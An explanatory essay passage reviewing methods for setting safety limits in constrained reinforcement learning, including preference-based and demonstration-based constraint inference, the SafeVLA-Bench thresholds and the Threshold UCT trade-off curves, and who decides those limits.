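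In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li and colleagues learn both the cost and the limit from such judgements. They treat a label of "safe" or "unsafe" as a comparison with an imagined run whose true cost is at the limit. They give that run a learned cost of 0, much as Dai and colleagues did with an answer on the boundary between harmful and harmless. They also use the same formula to turn learned costs into probabilities. They then train the robot to keep its average learned cost at or below 0.

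For the robot and driving tasks, software made these judgements using limits that Li and colleagues had already set, with up to 20,000 judgements for each method. They explain that asking people during training would be too expensive and simulated judgements make experiments repeatable. Only the language-model experiment used human judgements, which came from Dai and colleagues' data. The robot experiments therefore test whether an algorithm can recover a known limit, but can't show what limit people would choose.

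Li and colleagues' results show how a learned limit can go wrong. On the Button task, PPO-BT, a comparison method that learns costs in the standard way, predicted 82 per cent of the labels correctly, slightly more than their own method. Its robot also met the learned limit of 0, with an average learned cost of −0.51. Yet its true cost was 50.78, well above the true limit of 40. In a real application with only human labels, developers would have seen good predictions and a robot that met its limit, and might not have noticed the extra collisions.

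Li and colleagues attribute the error to the distribution of costs. One collision often leads to others, so a few runs have very high costs. The standard method learns to rank runs correctly but underestimates the cost of the worst ones, which lowers the estimated average.

Their remedy is a "dead zone". Training normally pushes the learned cost of an unsafe run above 0, but with a dead zone it pushes it above a larger number, δ. This raises the costs of the worst runs, which raises the average. The table gives the robot's true cost for different values of δ in the first stage of training.

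| δ | True cost on Goal (limit 20) | True cost on Push (limit 35) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.05 | 42.50 |
| 0.1 | 27.46 | 40.26 |
| 1 | 18.50 | 34.86 |
| 2 | 16.49 | 30.91 |

On Goal, the robot had 70 per cent more collisions with δ at 0 than at 2, although the rule for labelling a run unsafe was the same. This technical-looking setting therefore influences how much harm the robot causes. Li and colleagues preferred a value of 1 because it brought the learned costs closest to the true ones, a comparison they could make only in simulation. They also adjusted δ later in training by comparing the share of runs predicted to be unsafe with the share labelled unsafe. Developers could make this second comparison with human labels too.

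Human labels would also be less consistent. When Li and colleagues made 5 per cent of the labels wrong on Goal, the distance between the learned and true costs rose from 16.8 to 24.5. At 30 per cent it rose to 82.8, slightly worse than PPO-BT's 79.6. In Safe RLHF, annotators agreed about harm 66.5 per cent of the time. If all their disagreements came from independent mistakes, each annotator would be wrong on roughly one comparison in five. But some disagreements arise because people tolerate different amounts of risk. A learned limit merges their views into a compromise that perhaps none of them would have chosen.

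Low and colleagues use even simpler feedback, in which a person accepts or rejects a whole run or the first part of it. Their model gives each step a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies the factors to predict the chance that the run is acceptable. If three steps have factors of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98, the predicted chance is 49 per cent, and the second step is the likely problem. The robot then trains to avoid such steps.

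They tested this on 12 simulated tasks and report that the robots learned to meet the constraint without receiving the cost or the limit. But the researchers had again generated the benchmark labels from a preset cost and limit. They also ran a small study with human feedback.

In this method, the designer still has to choose the share of runs that must be acceptable, which Low and colleagues set at 90 per cent. An outsider can easily understand this figure and ask why one unacceptable run in ten should be allowed. The value judgement is therefore split between the people who label the runs and the designer, who decides how often a robot may fail their test.

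### Learning a limit from demonstrations

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) infers constraints from what experts do. It assumes the experts maximise a known reward while respecting an unknown constraint. The method finds the best policy under its current guess at the constraint, then changes the guess to make that policy more costly while keeping the experts' average cost within a threshold. It repeats these steps until the learned policy resembles the experts' behaviour.

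Gaurav and colleagues set the threshold by hand. They argue that this loses nothing, because multiplying the cost and the threshold by the same number leaves the constraint unchanged. For example, a limit of 25 contacts is the same as a limit of 50 if every contact counts double. This is correct if the learned cost can take any value, but in their experiments the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, so a threshold above the number of steps in an episode would never constrain anything.

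On four small simulated problems, the mean squared error between the learned and true constraints was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.31 for two other methods. The researchers also applied the method to recordings of German highway traffic, where it learned a constraint on the car's speed and its gap to the vehicle in front. They treated the situations that drivers had been in as acceptable, so the result depends on whose driving they recorded, as it does for following-distance constants fitted to traffic records.

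### Borrowing a limit from an outside measurement

Another approach is to take the limit from a source unrelated to the system's performance. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that use camera images to follow spoken-style instructions. Existing tests usually record only whether the robot completed its task, so a robot can pass even if it slams a bottle into a shelf. Fan and colleagues add safety rules with published thresholds, which they fixed before evaluating any robot.

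| What the rule limits | Threshold | Source or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people |
| Movement of an object that is not part of the task | 5 mm | Separates touching an object from pushing it; also refers to earlier robot-safety research |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° | A cautious stand-in for spilling or tipping |
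| Torque in the arm's joints | 87 N·m | The hardware limit for four joints of a Franka Panda arm |

Some of these limits have a stronger basis than others. The torque limit is based on the machine itself, though it is lenient for the weaker wrist joints. The force limit comes from a recognised standard for forces on parts of the human body, but the simulations contain no people, and Fan and colleagues apply the same 200 N to contact with furniture and other objects. A force that a person can tolerate might shatter a glass and leave a steel worktop unmarked. The thresholds of 5 mm and 15° are sensible stand-ins, but how far a cup can tilt without spilling depends on how full it is.

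Fan and colleagues therefore describe these limits as proxies that others can audit and recalibrate, not as certification limits, and say they did not adjust them for each object or task. The simulator also calculates contact only once per step, which smooths out brief impacts and makes the measured forces depend partly on the software. A robot that passes has complied with the rules for its task but may still be unsafe in a real kitchen.

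They tested 24 robot policies. On a set of tabletop tasks, the fifteen best, all with success rates above 90 per cent, still broke a rule in 18 to 28 per cent of runs. On a set of kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of each policy's successful runs broke at least one rule. To check how much the results depended on the thresholds, they rescored the same runs with some thresholds set at 0.5 to 2.5 times their original values. The rankings stayed mostly the same, with an average agreement of 0.84, where 1 means the same order. Halving the force limit changed the safety rankings much more, with an agreement of 0.55. The thresholds are therefore more reliable for comparing policies than for estimating how many runs are unsafe.

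The benchmark also measures how badly a robot breaks a rule. Contacts of 201 N and 500 N both exceed the limit, but the first scores 0.005 for severity and the second scores the maximum of 1. This partly addresses the old complaint that chance constraints treat a shortage of one barrel the same as a shortage of a million.

An outside threshold also makes it harder to relax a rule quietly when the results are bad. On one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule. On three other tasks, even the best policy broke a rule in more than half of its successful runs. Fan and colleagues kept the rules and published these results. They don't settle whether such tasks require heavy contact or whether the rule should be relaxed, and they leave that decision to whoever specifies the task.

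Performance still affects which rules apply. Fan and colleagues drop the tilt rule when a robot carries an empty bowl or a sealed carton, because nothing can spill. They also drop it when a robot puts a bottle into a wine rack, because the task requires a tilt of about 60 degrees. Only this second exemption is made to get the task done. Because the published method lists the exemptions, readers can dispute each one separately.

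The thresholds can also guide training. Fan and colleagues took pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe, and trained a policy to prefer the safe one. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent. A developer who saw only the success rate would have had no reason to prefer the new policy.

### Calculating the whole trade-off curve

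Developers can also avoid choosing a limit themselves by showing the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, what is attainable at each possible limit. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) describes a planning method that estimates the trade-off curve between cost and reward as it runs. Before each decision, the program simulates many possible sequences of actions. For each action, it keeps the combinations of future cost and reward that seem attainable and discards any that others beat.

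It then finds the two points on the curve just below and just above the limit, and chooses between them at random. If the warehouse robot's program had found only the points with 16 contacts and 40 parcels and with 36 contacts and 60 parcels, a limit of 25 would give the second point a probability of

(25 − 16) / (36 − 16) = 0.45

The average would then be 25 contacts and 49 parcels. After each action, the program updates the limit for the rest of the run.

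Kurečka and colleagues report that their method significantly outperformed leading earlier ones, including on a simulation of a self-driving car in Manhattan. Earlier methods either had trouble staying within the limit or were so cautious that they achieved little. Someone still has to set the limit for the new method, which uses all of it whenever costlier actions bring more reward. If the method finds no way to meet the limit, it takes the action with the lowest expected cost, so the program carries on with the job even when the limit is very strict.

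To encourage the search for safe actions, the program adds a point with zero cost and zero reward to the estimated curve for each newly explored situation, even if its simulations have found no safe option there. A deployer who chooses from the curve too early might therefore believe that a harmless option exists when none does.

A single policy could also take the limit as an input, so that the deployer can change it without more training. The method from Chittepu and colleagues already allows this for language models, because changing the limit only requires recalculating a multiplier. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) proposes separating what the system has learned about how its surroundings behave from the rewards and costs, so that developers can replace the costs and keep the rest. This matters because a deployer may disagree about what counts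 as harm as well as how much to allow.

The main objection is that showing people the curve may encourage them to choose a limit based on return. A warehouse manager knows what ten more parcels are worth, but may have little idea how nine more contacts will affect the people near the shelves. The 2020 census gives this objection some support, since users who saw trial tables at several privacy budgets mostly asked for more accuracy.

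A limit chosen without the trade-off curve can be needlessly loose. Li and colleagues' running robots gained little return when their limit rose from 5 to 20, but results at 20 alone would not have shown this. A published curve also makes the deployer's judgement visible. If a company chooses a limit of 49 contacts a shift, anyone can see that it was unwilling to give up about 0.71 of a parcel to avoid one more contact, and workers can say whether they agree.

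A deployer could get much of this benefit and reduce the temptation by setting a maximum from evidence about harm before looking at the curve. It could then use the curve only to look for stricter limits that reduce performance only slightly. The curve would also be more useful if it showed expected injuries beside the number of contacts, though someone would have to measure them.

### Who would make the decision

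The proposals differ in how clearly they identify the person who makes the remaining choice.

| Proposal | What somebody still has to choose | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening at a stated cost | Starting limit and relaxation cost | Whoever trains the system |
| Learning from judgements | Labels and the share of runs that must be acceptable | The people labelling the runs, and the designer |
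| Learning from demonstrations | Which experts to copy | The researchers, while the experts may not know they are setting a limit |
| Borrowing an outside measurement | Which source to use and when the rule applies | The researchers, drawing partly on a standards body |
| Calculating the trade-off curve | The limit itself | The deployer |

Calculating the curve gives the clearest answer, but the deployer usually gains from a higher return and may bear little of the harm. Learning from judgements could give the choice to the people at risk, if developers asked them to label the runs. For example, a warehouse could show its workers recordings of the robot and ask which shifts they would accept. None of the robot experiments described here recruited labellers because they were at risk.

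Borrowing a measurement comes closest to naming an institution, because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the specification behind the 200 N limit. But ISO did not decide that 200 N was acceptable for a robot handling crockery. The researchers who applied the limit there would be the ones to question if it proved too high.
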